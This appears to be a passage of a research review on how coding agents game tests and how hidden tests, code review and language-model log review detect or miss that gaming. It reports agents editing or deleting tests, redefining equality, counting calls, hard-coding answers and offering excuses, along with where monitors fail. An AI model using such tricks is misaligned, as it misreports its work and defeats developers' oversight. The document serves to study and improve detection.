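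GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests, which was the main method of the Claude models.
- They changed what "equal" means. GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any text.
- They kept a record of earlier calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second one.
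- They wrote special cases for the values in a particular test.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench equivalent, letting agents stop and ask for a person reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance, but agents could still write special cases and alter comparisons.

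Passing an altered test proves a violation only if the test contradicts the specification, which is sometimes debatable. For example, a Django issue asked the developers to replace two outdated setting names, *db* and *passwd*. The altered test required the old name to take priority when a user supplied both the old and new names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues count this as gaming but say they cannot tell whether the model invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

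The benchmark also measures what agents do when no honest solution can pass, which is rare in ordinary work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, who built a benchmark from solvable problems, add that a user would arguably want a wrong test corrected.

### Reviewing short programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with language-model review on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. It hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a folder that the agent could edit. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

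Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. When the researchers read them, they found:

| Reason for failing the hidden tests | Programs |
|---|---|
| Gaming, such as stored answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that works for many inputs but not in general | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an edge case | 1 |

If a tester flagged every such failure as gaming, at least four of the 14 flags would be wrong. Each of those four programs failed only one hidden test, so a tester could review the programs that failed several first.

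Hidden tests also missed three of Claude's shortcuts, which passed every visible and hidden test because the test inputs were poorly chosen. In other cases, Claude stored a few answers but still failed some visible tests, so a check limited to programs that passed every visible test would have skipped these programs.

For the review, a language model received the problem and the final program, but not the tests or the work log. The comparison covered 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were cases of test gaming. On the problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes.

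Nine of the 154 problems had ambiguous or faulty tests, and GPT-5 made two false alarms and two misses on these. Both misses involved a problem with a wrong expected answer. Since GPT-5 could not see the tests, a program fitted to that answer may have looked like an ordinary mistake. In one of the false alarms, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer. The program calculated the right value and then formatted it to match known answers, which the researchers did not count as gaming.

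The ranking of the best reviewers means little because there were only 12 true cases. The researchers read every program that a check had flagged but only spot-checked the others, so they may have missed some gaming. Gabor and colleagues have since tested newer agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the newest reviewer they have tested is still GPT-5. Better reviewers could hardly improve on these results, because models from 2024 and early 2025 already made almost no mistakes on the clear problems.

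Gabor and colleagues also checked whether the agents had changed the test files. Gemini deleted the test script several times, always after writing a correct program, apparently to tidy up. In another run it edited the script, partly to remove the time limit. The researchers classed this as gaming, although the program was correct and passed the original tests.

### Reviewing larger projects

Review is much harder when a program has many files and the agent has worked on it for a long time. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to read the work logs of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The two models detected 86 to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 detected 42 to 50% and Opus 4 57 to 65%. In the Django case, for example, Opus 4 accepted the claim of backward compatibility.

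The researchers also had both models review successful runs on the original tasks. Most of the flagged runs they read did contain gaming, so the share of runs flagged is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

SWE-bench is still harder for newer AI reviewers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in coding environments that rewarded gaming. Some versions had already learned a set of written rules, one of which forbade gaming. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 then reviewed these models' logs, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 2% of honest runs.

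The reviewers caught most of the gaming on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, although Haiku 4.5 missed more when it could not see the agent's reasoning. On SWE-bench, all three caught less of the gaming by the models trained on rules than by the model without that training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the rule-trained models gamed tasks where gaming is harder to recognise. The experiment used one small model, so it can't show whether training on rules has the same effect on larger ones.

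### What TRACE's 63% means

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 work logs covering 54 types of gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the logs, and software engineers reviewed them. The agent games the task in 268 logs and works honestly in the other 249. In one log, an agent that is supposed to make a program faster extends the time limit instead.

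GPT-5.2 had the best result, a macro F1 score of 63%, which the paper incorrectly describes as detecting 63% of the gaming. F1 combines the share of a class that the reviewer identifies with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, gaming and honest.

GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 score of 63% when it could compare several logs at once, and 45% when it read each log alone. Random guessing on all 517 logs would score about 50%. We can't tell from the 45% how many gaming logs GPT-5.2 caught. A reviewer that flagged only one in eight of the 268 gaming logs and no honest ones would also score 45%, the average of its F1 scores of 0.22 for gaming logs and 0.68 for honest ones.

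Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like this hypothetical reviewer when it read logs one at a time. Every log it flagged was a gaming log, but it missed most gaming logs. False alarms were also uncommon among the three best models, which all flagged the same honest log in 3.5% of cases. Each model's false-alarm rate may be higher, because this figure leaves out honest logs that only one or two of them flagged.

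Models recognised altered tests and stored answers fairly well, but did much worse on gaming that depends on context, such as using leaked information. They often accepted a bad solution because the user in the log had accepted it, or because the agent had admitted its shortcomings. Some treated gaming as merely poor engineering.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on TRACE and five other collections, some of them unrelated to code. The six reviewers were mostly small, cheap models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-alarm rate, flagging 2.2% of honest cases, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%.

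For four of the stronger models, accuracy on TRACE and on MALT, METR's collection of agent work logs, was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other sources. Their overall accuracy was 86 to 93%, so they must still have judged more than 70% of these logs correctly. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's score of 45%, and suggests that the wording of the question and the choice of measure matter as much as the model. Quan and colleagues also left out the longest logs, which may be the hardest to review.

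### False alarms at realistic rates

Many studies report AUC, the probability that a reviewer finds a random gaming log more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 logs of exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A language model reviewing them had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.92 when the researchers removed the agents' reasoning from the logs.

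A review with a high AUC can still miss a lot of gaming. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.947 on a version of these logs without the prompts that had encouraged the agents to look for exploits. At a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs, the review caught only 62% of the gaming.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve gaming. At those rates, the reviewer would catch about 12 of them and also flag 49 honest runs, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a person checks each flag, but a developer who automatically punished every flagged run would mostly punish honest work.

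Reviewers also need to see how the grader reached its result. In an experiment from *BenchShield* (2026), a model reviewed runs using the task, the agent's work log and the outcome, but no record of how the grader had reached that outcome. The model missed 65% of the gaming and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. A log shows what the agent tried, but whether the attempt affected the score depends on how the grader works.

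### Separating gaming from honest failure

Honest failures with a high score are the hardest runs to judge. Kezendirane (2026) built a small task to produce such runs in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent must match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. The agent can cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking orders complete without doing the work.

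Kezendirane labels each run by undoing the suspected manipulation and recalculating the score. Suppose the agent completes three of six orders correctly and removes the other three from the list. Its score is 100%, but restoring the missing orders lowers it to 50%, so the manipulation raised the score. If the agent instead works on all six and gets three wrong, its score is also 100%, but there is no manipulation to undo. In both runs, the score is 50 points higher than the real progress.

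Three reviewers and a simple program judged the same 60 runs, which included 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures:

| Reviewer | Gaming attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that describes gaming by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that lists the two exploits | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt that lists the two exploits | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 |
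| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt that describes gaming by its effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Program with a fixed rule for each exploit | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the 8B model's prompt only replaced missed gaming with false alarms. The fixed rules worked best, but only because somebody already knew the exploits. Kezendirane then scripted another exploit, in which the agent adds easy orders to the list to raise the share completed. Gemini flagged none of 5 such runs, and none of 25 more in a repeat. It usually described the extra orders accurately but did not recognise that they inflated the score. The task is tiny and involves no programming, so the rates are weak evidence about code review, but the same confusion can arise whenever a reviewer knows only that the score is too high.

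### What each check can detect

The checks look at different evidence, so they miss different kinds of divergence:

| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Any fault that a hidden input exposes, whatever its cause | Faults outside the hidden inputs, and tampering that accompanies a correct program |
| Tests that contradict the specification | A model's tendency to put the tests first | Honest mistakes, and gaming on ordinary tasks |
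| Comparison of test files before and after | Edited or deleted tests | Stored answers and other tricks inside the program |
| Review of the final code | Stored answers and obvious special cases | Tampering elsewhere, and tricks that look like reasonable design |
| Review of the work log | Tampering and copied answers, if the log shows them | Exploits the reviewer does not recognise, and most honest mistakes, which it is not looking for |

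Developers should use hidden tests to decide whether to accept a program, because the tests reject wrong behaviour without anyone having to judge its cause. They need to run on a clean copy of the project, or the agent's changes to the test files could affect them too. Code review is more useful for deciding what to do next. If the agent stored the test answers in the code, the developer should restrict access to the tests or change the reward. If it made an honest mistake, adding a test that exposes the mistake may be enough.

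Gabor and colleagues suggest running hidden tests first to reduce the cost of review. But reviewing only the programs that fail would miss shortcuts like the three Claude took, which passed every hidden test. A reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the passing programs.

Holding back part of an existing suite may not be enough. Hiding a third of the torture suite's programs would not have exposed the weakness in Claude's C Compiler, because the suite contains no invalid programs that the compiler should reject.
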